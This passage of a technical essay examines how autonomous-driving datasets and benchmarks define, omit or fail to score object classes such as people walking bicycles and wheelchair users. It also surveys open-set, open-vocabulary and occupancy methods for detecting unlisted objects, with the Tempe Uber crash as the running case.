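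Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* defines a bicyclist as a "person actively riding a bicycle" and has a separate class for bicycles, so Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle, would have been labeled a pedestrian next to a bicycle. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 classes and eight attributes, which are extra fields attached to a box. It has no cyclist class, but one attribute records whether a bicycle has a rider, so the result would probably be the same.

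*Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) describes a convention common in image datasets that separate pedestrians from riders, as Cityscapes does, of labeling anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian. This works for someone pushing a bicycle, but a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down is also labeled a pedestrian. In nuScenes, moving bicycles average 4 metres per second and moving pedestrians 1.3, so a forecast based on that label could be badly wrong when the light changes.

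SemanticKITTI has a nearly opposite rule. Its "bicyclist" class includes people standing "within arm reach" of a bicycle, so Herzberg would probably have counted as a bicyclist. The KITTI benchmark has classes for pedestrians and cyclists but none for a person walking a bicycle. The *Mixed Signals* dataset (2025) defines pedestrians as people "traveling on foot", which would include her.

None of these class lists records that the person is pushing the bicycle. Scale AI, the company that labeled nuScenes, offers its customers an optional class called "Pedestrian with Object" for people pushing bicycles, carts or strollers, but the class also includes people riding scooters and skateboards, who move quite differently. A concept paper from ASAM, a standards body for vehicle testing, proposes a more flexible solution in which labels record relations between objects. Its example is a pedestrian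 and a bicycle.

Leaving out the relation between a person and the bicycle they are pushing may not matter much for predicting their path, since they move like a pedestrian. The conflicting rules are a bigger problem for anyone who combines datasets, because a model trained on both SemanticKITTI and Waymo would receive contradictory labels for the same kind of scene.

### Categories that nuScenes annotates but does not score

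The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains how its makers reduced 23 classes to 10 for the detection benchmark. They merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Nine classes disappeared from the scoring:

- wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices
- animals
- debris
- objects that people push or pull, such as shopping carts
- bicycle racks
- ambulances and police vehicles

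According to *data card nuScenes*, labelers drew 503 boxes for wheelchairs (about 0.04% of the total), 1,072 for strollers, 395 for personal mobility devices and 3,016 for debris. The 10,000-box minimum explains why these classes disappeared, but not why the class for pushed and pulled objects also disappeared, since it had 24,605 boxes.

Police officers had only 727 boxes, but they stayed in the benchmark because its designers merged them into "pedestrian", along with children and construction workers. The designers could have merged wheelchair users into "pedestrian" too. That would have lost the detail that the person uses a wheelchair, but the benchmark would still check whether a model detects the person, which it no longer does with the class removed.

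The table shows how the three main box datasets treat the same kinds of object.

| | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchairs | own class, not scored | no class of their own | own class, scored |
| Strollers | own class, not scored | separate boxes for the child and the person pushing | own class, scored |
| Animals | own class, not scored | no box class | dogs scored, other animals not |
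| Debris | own class, not scored | no box class | no class |
| Emergency vehicles | ambulance and police classes, not scored | part of "vehicle" | ambulances under "truck", fire trucks under "large vehicle" |

Waymo's other labels are more detailed than its boxes. The dataset's description lists 23 categories for lidar points and 28 for camera images, including "ground animal" and "bird". Researchers who train only on the boxes don't get this detail.

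Argoverse 2 has the best coverage of the three, but its definitions still leave gaps. "Wheelchair" means the chair, and it isn't clear whether the person in it is a "pedestrian" or a "wheeled rider". The four unscored classes are animals, railed vehicles, trailers carrying traffic lights, and "official signalers", according to py123d's *Argoverse 2*, the documentation for a data conversion tool. "Official signalers" is the closest class to the officer in Waymo's recall over manual traffic control.

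A newer list can also lose a category. *Argoverse* (2019) had a class for emergency vehicles, but Argoverse 2 doesn't, even though it has twice as many classes. "Truck" is a correct label for an ambulance, but it leaves out that other drivers must make way. *Mixed Signals* includes an emergency vehicle class.

### How an omission becomes blindness in training

Many perception models use a closed-set classifier, a model that must give every input one of the labels it was trained on. It computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

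*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier has no way to express that an object belongs to none of the classes.

Suppose a classifier's only classes are vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and a deer walks into view. The scores might be 1.0 for vehicle, 2.0 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. Softmax takes their exponentials, 2.72, 7.39 and 1.65, and divides each by the total, 11.76, which gives probabilities of 23%, 63% and 14%. The classifier labels the deer a pedestrian with 63% probability because the other two classes fit it even less well. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score would give the same probabilities. An object that matches every class weakly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches a class strongly.

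Detectors have to find objects as well as name them, so they usually have a way to report that a location contains nothing of interest. In a softmax detector, this is an extra class called "background". During training, any location without a human label counts as background. If an image contains a wheelchair user whom nobody labeled, the detector is trained to classify that location as background.

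The penalty for a wrong answer is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the detector gave to the class labeled correct, here background. If the detector gives the wheelchair user an 80% probability of being a pedestrian and a 20% probability of being background, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If it gives background 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. Training adjusts the detector to reduce this loss, which pushes it toward ignoring the person.

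Many current detectors replace softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, which lets them give a deer a low probability for every class. But training still treats an unlabeled person as a "no" for every class, so predicting "pedestrian" with 80% probability adds −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61 to the loss.

The effect depends on how well the detector can tell unlabeled objects from labeled ones. If 40 people look alike to the detector and only 30 are labeled "pedestrian", training loss is lowest when it gives each of the 40 a 75% probability of being a pedestrian. It would probably still detect all of them. If the detector can easily recognize the unlabeled group, for example by the wheels of a wheelchair, the loss is lowest when it gives that group a probability near zero. A few unlabeled examples among many labeled pedestrians may make little difference in practice, so measuring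 the effect on a particular detector requires an experiment.

Developers can also remove the penalty by excluding a region from training. In nuScenes, labelers drew one box around a whole bicycle rack instead of a box around each bike, so the nuScenes team deleted all lidar points inside the racks before training one of its detectors. This avoided penalising the detector for finding those bikes, but also prevented it from learning from them.

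### How a benchmark score hides what is missing

Dataset makers often exclude objects from scoring. Waymo marks some areas, such as the far side of a highway, as "no label zones", and its scoring software requires users to report which of their detections overlap with one. Its labelers also skip a possible pedestrian if they can't recognise it as one from the camera image. Argoverse 2 includes labels only for objects within 5 metres of the drivable area. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an unlabeled person sitting on a front porch. These rules save work and avoid penalising models over doubtful cases, but they also mean the score doesn't measure how models handle those cases.

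A made-up example shows how much the rules can matter. In a test with 98 people on foot and two wheelchair users, a detector finds 90 of the people on foot and neither of the wheelchair users.

| How the benchmark treats wheelchair users | Reported recall |
|---|---|
| As a separate class | 92% for pedestrians, 0% for wheelchair users, average 46% |
| Merged into "pedestrian" | 90% |
| Ignored | 92% |

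The detector is the same in each case, but only the first rule shows the failure. The third gives a slightly better score than the second because it removes two misses. If the benchmark deletes the wheelchair labels but still scores those places, a better detector can do worse, because finding both wheelchair users and calling them pedestrians would count as two false alarms.

nuScenes provides a real example of how strongly the choice of objects can affect a score. One of its lidar detectors had an average precision of about 1% for bicycles, on a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms. When the researchers counted only bicycles on roads and sidewalks, the figure rose to 30%. Their explanation is that many of the others were parked and partly hidden. Both figures are useful, but someone who saw only the second would have a very different impression of the detector.

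The share of lidar points lost by removing rare classes is a poor guide to safety, because a small object contributes few points however dangerous it would be to hit. *Learning 3D Semantic Segmentation with only 2D Image Supervision* (2021) worked with 44 classes but reported results for only the 21 that appeared in at least three scenes, with at least 1,000 lidar points in each. This removed just 0.66% of about 50 million points. The researchers had a statistical reason, since a score based on one or two animals would be unreliable.

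How a benchmark combines class scores also affects what researchers work on. KITTI ranks models separately for each class, and Fong and colleagues report that most papers compare results only for cars of medium difficulty. The nuScenes benchmark averages scores over its ten classes, so bicycles count as much as cars. This encourages researchers to improve results on rare classes, but only those among the ten.

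### Results for people who use mobility aids

People who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes are rare in driving datasets. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) added age, sex, skin tone and means of transport to the labels of more than 90,000 people in widely used datasets. It found that wheelchair users, children and users of personal mobility devices were extremely underrepresented.

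The number of boxes overstates how many different people a model learns from. Scenes in nuScenes last 20 seconds and are labeled twice per second, so one person can account for about 40 boxes. Its 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs. Waymo's data similarly has 67,000 cyclist boxes but only 620 separate tracks.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether including these classes was enough by training CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on all 26 scored classes in Argoverse 2. Its mean average precision was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it performed poorly on wheelchairs, strollers, dogs and wheeled devices such as scooters. By December 2022, the best score they list had reached 0.46.

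The researchers say the detector performed poorly "despite significant amounts of training data". Each scored class has at least 6,000 boxes, but Argoverse 2's 15-second scenes are labeled ten times per second, so one object can account for 150 boxes and 6,000 boxes could represent only 40 objects. The detector may have had too few different wheelchairs to learn from. Their small size and resemblance to other objects may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It does show that adding a name to the class list isn't enough to produce a reliable detector.

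*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents a dataset specifically for mobility aids. The researchers filmed volunteers outdoors and divided them into nine categories: pedestrians, cane users, two for walker users (walking or resting) and five for wheelchairs. Two of the wheelchair categories are for someone using a wheelchair alone and someone pushing an empty one. The other three apply when one person pushes another, and cover the pusher, the seated person and the whole group.

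Liu and colleagues tested seven detectors and three trackers on these data. YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN detected people best, while the choice of tracker made relatively little difference. The study shows that researchers can deliberately collect examples of a rare group instead of waiting for a fleet to drive past them. But volunteers in a planned recording are easier to capture clearly than strangers in traffic, so good results on this dataset would not guarantee the same on the road.

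The evidence of a problem is therefore strongest for the datasets and the research models trained on them. None of these studies measured how often a commercial robotaxi fails to detect a wheelchair user or whether it predicts the person's movement correctly.

### How practical choices became standards

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, helps explain why class lists are hard to change. They studied systems such as the International Classification of Diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argue that people design categories for particular tasks, within practical limits. Once forms, databases and other standards depend on those categories, changing them becomes difficult, and people stop noticing that anyone chose them.

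Cityscapes reports that it selected classes by how often they appeared, how relevant they were, how much work they took to annotate and how well they matched older datasets. Detailed labeling and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image, so a shorter list saved a great deal of money. SemanticKITTI did not create a separate class for riders because a single lidar scan contained too few points to distinguish a rider from the bicycle or motorcycle.

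BikeScenes, a dataset made for bicycles several years later, has 29 classes, including one for bike paths. In the dataset's first experiments, the researchers tested models trained on SemanticKITTI, so they had to convert their labels to SemanticKITTI's 19 classes, which don't include bike paths. They merged bike paths into "road" and ignored labels that had no equivalent. This was sensible because it allowed a comparison with existing models, and the published labels keep the bike path class for later work. But if researchers do the same with every new dataset, the old list will stay in use.

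Standards bodies can also move a group from one category to another. ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, part of a format for describing simulated traffic scenarios, used to have three types of pedestrian: pedestrian, wheelchair and animal. ASAM has since aligned its categories across several standards and now advises users to describe a wheelchair as a type of vehicle, which may make sense for simulating motion because a wheelchair has wheels. "Animal" remains a type of pedestrian, so a tester who selects every "pedestrian" for crosswalk tests would now get animals but no wheelchair users, unless the tester added them separately.

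Bowker and Star explain why a list persists, but they don't prove that the list causes accidents. Lists can also grow. Argoverse 2 has twice as many classes as its predecessor and scores detection on 26 of them instead of three. Its makers expanded the list so that researchers could test how well systems detect strollers and wheelchairs.

### Companies' private class lists

Companies can argue that public datasets reveal little about the software in their cars, because their own class lists are mostly unpublished and may be much longer. Waymo's publications support this. Its public labels treat a person on a kick scooter or skateboard as a pedestrian, but *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) states that the system needs to distinguish these riders from people on foot, because riders can travel much faster and change direction suddenly. Riders passing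 within 3 metres at more than 5 metres per second were 17 times as common in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in Waymo's earlier service area in Chandler, Arizona.

Waymo's *beyond the bike lane* (2021) likewise states that its software needs to recognise tandems, recumbent bikes, velomobiles (enclosed pedal vehicles) and tricycles. The public dataset has one class for all their riders. Both publications describe what the software needs to do, but neither lists the software's classes or gives an error rate for each.

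The reply is therefore a good reason not to assume that a robotaxi has the same gaps as a public dataset, but it doesn't show that private lists are complete. Uber's list had only four classes, fewer than half the number scored in the nuScenes benchmark.

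## Experiments on detecting objects outside the class list

No class list covers everything that can turn up on a road, so researchers have looked for ways for software to detect objects that are not on its list, which they call open-set detection. In a typical experiment, they train a model on an ordinary class list and test it on scenes that contain unlisted objects, which they usually call anomalies. The model scores every image pixel or lidar point for how unfamiliar it is, and it does well if the anomalies score higher than everything else.

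*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known test of this kind for camera images. An object counts as an anomaly if it fits none of the 19 classes scored in the Cityscapes benchmark. One track has 100 street images from the web, in which 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unfamiliar vehicles, can appear anywhere. The other has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The researchers keep the correct labels private and score submissions on their own server to prevent entrants from tuning their methods to the labels.

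### Average precision and false positives

Most of these experiments report two measures. To calculate average precision (AP), researchers rank all points from most to least suspicious. At each anomalous point, they compute the precision, which is the share of anomalous points among that point and all those ranked above it. AP is the average of these values. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of normal points the model flags when the alarm threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of anomalous points.

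Suppose a scene has ten points, two of which lie on a fallen box, and a model ranks those two first and fourth most anomalous. The precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so AP, the average of the two, is 75%. With only two anomalous points, 95% recall requires flagging both. That means also flagging the points ranked second and third, which are two of the eight normal points, so FPR95 is 25%.

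In real scenes, normal points outnumber those on unlisted objects by far more. If a lidar scan has 100,000 points and 40 of them lie on an unlisted object, a model with an FPR95 of 1% flags 38 of the 40, along with about 1,000 normal points, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct. Because a low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms, it is useful to look at AP too.

### How a model scores unfamiliarity

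The simplest method uses the probabilities that a closed-set classifier already produces. It takes the highest one, called the maximum softmax probability, and subtracts it from 1. The deer in the earlier example, which the classifier labeled a pedestrian with 63% probability, would score 0.37, whereas a person the classifier recognized with 99% probability would score 0.01.

Softmax discards the overall level of the classifier's raw scores. The energy score keeps it. It is

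*E* = −ln Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ),

where *z*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*. The exponentials of the deer's raw scores added up to 11.76, so its energy is −ln 11.76 = −2.5. If every raw score were 10 lower, the energy would rise to 7.5, which marks the object as much less familiar.

Neither score helps if the classifier is confidently wrong. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) put a chair on a road, and their lidar model labeled it "other vehicle" with high certainty. The model often labeled large unlisted objects as pedestrians or vehicles.

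Mask-based methods propose a set of masks, each covering a region and carrying a class. One of them, RbA ("rejected by all"), gives the highest anomaly scores to places that no mask covers. It works well on camera images, but in Nekrasov and colleagues' lidar tests it had an AP below 1% and an FPR95 of 100%, so it could not catch 95% of the anomalous points without flagging all the normal ones. Overconfidence may be the reason here as well, because once a mask has labeled the chair a vehicle, RbA has no uncovered region to flag.

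Researchers can also train a model to expect unfamiliar shapes. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made artificial obstacles by raising patches of road surface in real lidar scans into smooth, irregular bumps. Their model, NDP, has a second set of outputs that represent unlisted objects, one for each listed class, and its score is

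*S* = *w* · ln(Σ exp(*z*) over all outputs / Σ exp(*z*) over the listed classes).

The logarithm is close to zero when the listed classes fit a point well, and it grows as the second set of outputs dominates. The model learns the weight *w*, which corrects for the model's bias toward very common classes such as road.

In one comparison relevant to the "other" class, they trained the same model using only the objects that dataset makers had left out of the class list as examples of the unknown. AP on their validation data was 2%, compared with 74% for the full method. These objects are mostly a few repeated things, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so the model probably learned to recognise street furniture rather than to notice unfamiliar objects.

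### Results for cameras and lidar

STU, by Nekrasov and colleagues, is the main public lidar test. They recorded 70 sequences with anomalies and held back 51 as a test set. Two of the sequences show objects they came across in traffic. For the other 68, they placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to warn of approaching cars. They scored only objects within 50 metres that had at least five lidar points.

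| Test | Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | PEBAL (2022) | 49.1% | 40.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | PEBAL (2022) | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| STU | Ensemble of three models (2025) | 5.2% | 58.1% |
| STU | LIDO (2026) | 15.0% | 34.3% |
| STU | NDP (2026) | 61.3% | 3.3% |

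The camera figures come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). Its scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan leave little room for improvement, though the benchmark's anomaly track has only 100 images. Mu and colleagues argue that earlier methods rely too much on unusual textures, and so can miss a traffic cone or a bin that looks familiar but is standing in the lane. They therefore built over 6,000 training images by moving roadside objects onto the road. Adding these raised AP on a related test from 92.1% to 94.1%. The gain is small, but the idea is useful because a class list doesn't record whether an object is in the wrong place. The model still falsely flagged a carriage and some distant mountains.

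Another approach compares parts of the image with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that this added 6.4 points to an existing method's score on the anomaly track, mostly by reducing false alarms in ordinary background.

Detection has been harder with lidar, although AP on the STU test set rose about twelvefold in a year. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, presented LIDO, which learns what the points of each listed class typically look like and flags points that resemble none of them. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, added eight cameras to LIDO and cut its FPR95 on the validation set from 34.9% to 10.6%. The combined system still wrongly flagged roughly 10,500 normal points per scan (20.55 million over 1,960 scans) to catch about 42 anomalous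 ones. NDP's FPR95 on the validation set was 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 false points per scan.

NDP does less well when scored on whole objects, which are what a car has to respond to, than on individual points. It found 26% of the objects in the STU test set, where an object counts as found only if the predicted and true sets of points overlap by more than half. A much simpler method that uses only the highest raw class score also found 26%. Judging by the published scores, NDP reported about 38 false objects for every 100 real ones, and the simpler method about 2,300. NDP's progress on this measure has therefore come from fewer false alarms, and it still misses most objects or outlines them too poorly to count. Some of these failures may matter little in practice, since a car could stop for a surfboard after detecting only a third of it.

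STU covers only clear days. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer set of 52 scenes that includes night, rain and snow. A model tested on it must correctly classify objects on the class list and detect unlisted ones at the same time, as a car's software would. Yan and colleagues found that unlisted objects remain a major challenge for current models.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle for these methods. LIDO takes 38 milliseconds per scan. A car travelling at 44.6 mph, the Uber car's speed in Tempe, moves less than a metre in that time. ReinSeg processes 21.8 frames per second and LARAD about 14. An ensemble of three lidar models run one after another took 861 milliseconds, during which the same car would travel 17 metres. All these speeds were measured on powerful graphics cards, which a car's other software would also need to use.

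### Finding an object and naming it

The older benchmarks show why it matters whether a test requires the correct label. For *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 scenes with nearly 6,000 unusual objects from three driving datasets. Their main comparison ignored the detectors' labels, so a detector got credit for finding a dog even if it called it a car. The best average recall was still only 12.8% across loose to very strict requirements for how well a box must fit. With the loosest, a 50% overlap, the best detector found about 25% of the objects, so the detectors were missing objects and not just mislabelling them. Recall also fell by more than 21 points on average for odd examples of familiar classes, such as an unusual cyclist.

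For *OpenAD* (2024), Xia, Li and colleagues labeled 6,597 unusual objects in 2,000 scenes from five public datasets. They counted a detection as correct only if both the position and the name were right. Detectors trained on the ten nuScenes classes had a recall of about 0% for classes they had not seen. A detector that put a perfect box around a deer but called it a pedestrian would have received no credit, so the result mainly confirms that a model can't give an object a name outside its class list.

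Open-vocabulary detectors are meant to remove that limit. They convert each region of an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and do the same for short texts such as "a wheelchair". Training on captioned images brings matching pictures and texts close together. The detector then compares the region's vector **v** with each text's vector **t**, usually by cosine similarity,

cos(**v**, **t**) = **v**·**t** / (|**v**| |**t**|),

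and chooses the text with the highest value. If a region scores 0.31 for "a wheelchair" and 0.24 for "a bicycle", the detector reports a wheelchair. An engineer can add a class by typing its name, without collecting new training data.

In the 2024 OpenAD tests, the best open-vocabulary detector for camera images had a recall of 10% for unseen classes in the nuScenes scenes. A version that also used lidar reached 13%. These models often reported things irrelevant to driving, such as the sky, or detected several parts of one object separately. They were also worse at familiar classes, for which the lidar version had a recall of 30%, compared with 60% for a specialist detector. Combining these two detectors gave a recall of 63% for familiar classes and 12% for unseen ones.

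Naming an object still seems to be harder than locating it. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) compares seven open-vocabulary detectors that estimate an object's position in three dimensions from a single camera, and identifies vocabulary rather than geometry as the main cause of failure. The car in the Tempe crash also had trouble classifying what it had detected.

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), short for Challenge of Out-of-Label, presents 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and drifting plastic bags. A system has to decide when the driver began to react, which object was the hazard and what to call it, and its final score is its average accuracy on the three tasks. However, the organisers supply a box around every candidate object, so a system could get a perfect score without being able to detect anything. They continued the work with a second workshop,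 described in *2COOOL* (2025).

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a list of names to choose from. Xia and colleagues used one to help label the OpenAD dataset by drawing a box around each object and asking the model what it was. They first compared three models and various prompts on 30 difficult images. The best combination correctly named about 90% of the objects in the whole dataset. All three models had difficulty with open manholes and wires lying on the road.

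An error rate of 10% is impressive for objects this odd, especially since the models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have followed. But a person or another program had already found the object and drawn the box around it. Models do much worse when they have to find the target themselves. *WildRoadBench* (2026) tests whether current models can locate road damage in drone images, and even the best earn less than half of the available score. Newer generations of the open models were not consistently better. A crack seen from a drone is very different from a sofa seen from a car, so these results are only indirect evidence about driving.

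The Tempe crash gives a rough idea of how fast such a model would have to be. After Herzberg stepped into the next lane, the car had about 1.7 seconds before it had to start braking, so a model would have had to produce its output faster than that to leave the planner time to act. Xia and colleagues did their labeling offline, where speed didn't matter, so their accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well a model could perform within that time.

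### The experimenters chose the surprises

In nearly all these tests, researchers chose the "unknown" objects in advance. Nekrasov and colleagues picked objects that did not appear in the labels of two training datasets. Yan and colleagues sorted theirs into six groups: packaging, furniture, tools, personal belongings, service equipment such as shopping carts, and debris. These are sensible choices, but they are limited to things a researcher can buy, carry and safely put on a road. None of the six groups includes people or animals, and a model that detects a ladder lying on the asphalt may still miss a loose horse.

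Some of the objects that datasets treat as unexpected are ordinary. Traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment make up most of the unusual objects in CODA because they fell outside the class list it used as standard. Chan and colleagues point out that Lost and Found, an older dataset, counted children as anomalies but not adults.

Even when researchers search real recordings, their search method limits what they find. To build the largest part of CODA, its makers grouped lidar points into objects, discarded the small and distant ones, and removed everything that an existing detector recognised. Xia and colleagues started from camera images instead, because lidar alone can miss cables or nails close to the road. They used a language model to pick out promising scenes for people to check, so an object the model missed had little chance of entering the dataset.

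The choice of test objects can change which method scores best. In Mu and colleagues' comparison, PixOOD reached an AP of 94% on a set of small objects derived from Lost and Found, while LARAD reached 78%. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, LARAD led with 97% to PixOOD's 69%. Results also vary within a benchmark. NDP's AP on STU fell from 74% on the validation sequences to 61% on the test sequences, and LIDO's fell from 28% to 15%, although the same team had collected both sets in the same way.

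The artificial obstacles used in training raise the same problem. NDP learned from bumps in the road surface, and *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) describes a model trained on those bumps and some other shapes. Such models may be good at detecting solid things that rise from the road but poor at detecting a hole, a cable at head height or a sheet of plastic in the air. STU's staged objects are mostly solid things on the road.

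A high score is good evidence that a method can generalise from its training classes to the kind of object in the test. But the test objects are not a random sample of what turns up on roads, so the score doesn't give the probability that a car will notice the next unfamiliar object it meets.

### A prompt and a name are not enough

Open-vocabulary detectors still need a class list, which they receive as a text prompt. For their tests on OpenAD, Xia and colleagues had to give each open-vocabulary detector a list made up of the common classes from the five datasets and two catch-all phrases, "object that affects traffic" and "others". The detector in *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) learns without human-labeled boxes but also needs a text prompt for each class. If the prompts don't include "wheelchair", the region in the earlier example is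 labeled a bicycle. A list of prompts is much easier to extend than a conventional class list, which helps once someone has noticed a gap.

Some detectors generate their own object names and need no prompt. The two in the OpenAD tests had recalls of 5% and 7% for unseen classes in the nuScenes scenes, below the best prompted detector. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tests vision-language models on a list of 232 concepts. Someone still had to write this list, but it includes road markings, weather and other conditions that most object lists omit.

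Even a correct name is useful only if the rest of the software can interpret it. If a detector reports "mobility scooter" and the prediction module has motion models only for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, an engineer must decide which one to use, or the software must fall back on a default. *VOLA* (2026) makes this point about rare objects in general, noting that driving software usually has built-in meanings for cars and pedestrians but not for a mattress or a loose tire. Its model predicts properties that matter for driving, each on an ordered scale, instead of a name. The model learned to do this in a simulator, and *VOLA* reports that the ability carried over to real scenes and to obstacles outside its training classes. This is promising because a planner could use the properties directly, even for an object nobody had named. But designers also have to choose the properties, and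 the model won't predict any they leave out.

### Whether open-set detection would have helped in Tempe

SegmentMeIfYouCan treats anything that fits the Cityscapes classes as normal. Those classes include people and bicycles, so Herzberg would not have counted as an anomaly, and a flawless anomaly detector could have ignored her without making an error under these rules. The rules for the obstacle track are more useful here because they count anything on the road as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a named class.

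If the Uber car had used a good open-set detector, it might have recognized the woman it hit as unfamiliar and labeled her "other" from start to finish. The software would then have kept her tracking history, because her label would never have changed. But its rules for "other" objects would still have treated her as stationary until she was in the car's path, when it was too late to stop, so the crash would have been much the same.

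A good open-vocabulary detector might have done better if someone had thought to include the label "person pushing a bicycle" and had linked it to the motion of a person walking. The results on naming suggest that this label could also have kept changing.

None of these benchmarks measures flickering, in which an object's label changes from moment to moment. SegmentMeIfYouCan scores single images. STU contains sequences, but Nekrasov and colleagues tested their models on one scan at a time and deliberately left out unusual situations such as collisions and unexpected driving. COOOL uses video, but its tasks cover only the hazard and the driver's reaction. A test closer to the Tempe crash would follow one moving object through a scene, count how often its label changed, and compare the path predicted at each moment with the path it took.

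An unfamiliarity score could still be a reason for caution in such a case. A car could slow down whenever an object's score was high or its label kept changing, without identifying the object. But it would also slow down for every false alarm, and Uber had delayed its car's emergency braking because of false alarms.

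## Systems that respond to occupied space or learn to drive without a class list

Occupancy prediction estimates which parts of the space around a car are filled and how they are moving, so the car can avoid a collision without identifying the object. In end-to-end driving, a single network learns to turn sensor data into a driving path without having to produce a list of objects first.

### From filled cells to a safe path

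*Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines a form of occupancy prediction that later researchers have adopted as a benchmark. The software first divides the space around the car into small cubes. In the version built on nuScenes recordings, each cube is 40 centimetres wide, and the grid reaches 40 metres from the car in each direction. The grid contains 200 × 200 × 16 cubes, or 640,000 in all. Halving the width of the cubes would multiply their number by eight, so a finer grid quickly requires much more computation.

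A neural network then combines the images from all the cameras and estimates whether each cell is free or filled. It also labels each filled cell, and Tian and colleagues include the label "general object" for anything that isn't on the class list.

Their benchmark leaves out motion, which planning requires. Tesla's version predicts each cell's probability of being occupied and its future motion, according to a 2022 summary by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Tesmanian's *Tesla found a solution to general obstacle detection*. The planner can project each occupied cell forward at its estimated velocity and reject any path on which the car would hit one.

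In Tempe, a forecast based only on Herzberg's movement would have been about right while the car was still 74 metres away. But a grid of this size would not have included her until she was 40 metres ahead, and the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits, so even a system with no false assumptions about her could have braked too late.

The class list also affects the training data. Nobody can reliably mark filled cells by hand in a photograph, so Tian and colleagues computed them from lidar. A cell is filled if it reflected a laser pulse, free if a pulse passed through it, and unobserved if neither happened. Because one scan leaves many gaps, they merged scans from different moments. Moving objects would smear in the merged data, so they used the boxes around labeled objects to extract those objects and merge them separately. They note that a running animal may have no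 box, which would blur its shape in the training data.

### Scores for general objects

Researchers score these predictions by intersection over union (IoU). For a given class, this is the number of cells assigned to it in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number assigned to it in at least one of them. Slight errors in position greatly lower the score for small objects. If an obstacle is two cells deep and the model places it one cell too far away, one cell overlaps out of three, so the IoU is 33%, even though a car would probably still brake in time.

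The table compares Tian and colleagues' own model with a recent one from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FDR-Occ*.

| Recordings | Model | IoU, general objects | IoU, cars or vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | CTF-Occ (2023) | 8.1% | 42.2% |
| nuScenes | FDR-Occ (2026) | 14.2% | 53.8% |
| Waymo | CTF-Occ (2023) | 6.3% | 28.1% |
| Waymo | FDR-Occ (2026) | 9.0% | 42.7% |

Scores on general objects have improved but remain far below the average for all classes. A model with a higher average can still do worse on them. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Waymo recordings, an older model averaged 24% over all classes and scored 7.5% on general objects, while a newer one averaged 30% and scored 6.5%.

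These low figures don't mean that the models miss nine out of ten unnamed obstacles. If a model fills the right cells for a rubbish bin but labels them "manmade", the bin counts as a miss for general objects, although a planner that avoids every filled cell would steer around it.

A second measure, described in *CGOcc* (2026), ignores labels by merging all 17 named classes into a single "occupied" category. Chen and colleagues' model scores 72.1% on this measure for nuScenes. But the 17 classes include road surface, pavements, buildings and vegetation, which take up much more space than loose objects, so a model could score well and still miss every sofa on the road. Neither measure gives the share of general objects whose cells the model marks as occupied, under any label, which would be the most useful number for safety.

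Researchers are also trying to predict occupancy with labels from an open vocabulary, as in *LegoOcc++* (2026). In indoor scenes, its predecessor reached an IoU of 59.5% for filled space but averaged only 21% over the named classes, so finding filled space again seems easier than naming what fills it.

### What companies have said about their designs

Before these benchmarks existed, Garnett, Oron and colleagues (2017), at General Motors, described a detector for all raised obstacles, whether or not they belonged to a known category. They combined it with an ordinary object detector because the general one could not classify obstacles or predict their motion. Most designs that companies have described since are similar combinations. The descriptions below are the companies' own, and none includes a rate of missed obstacles or false alarms.

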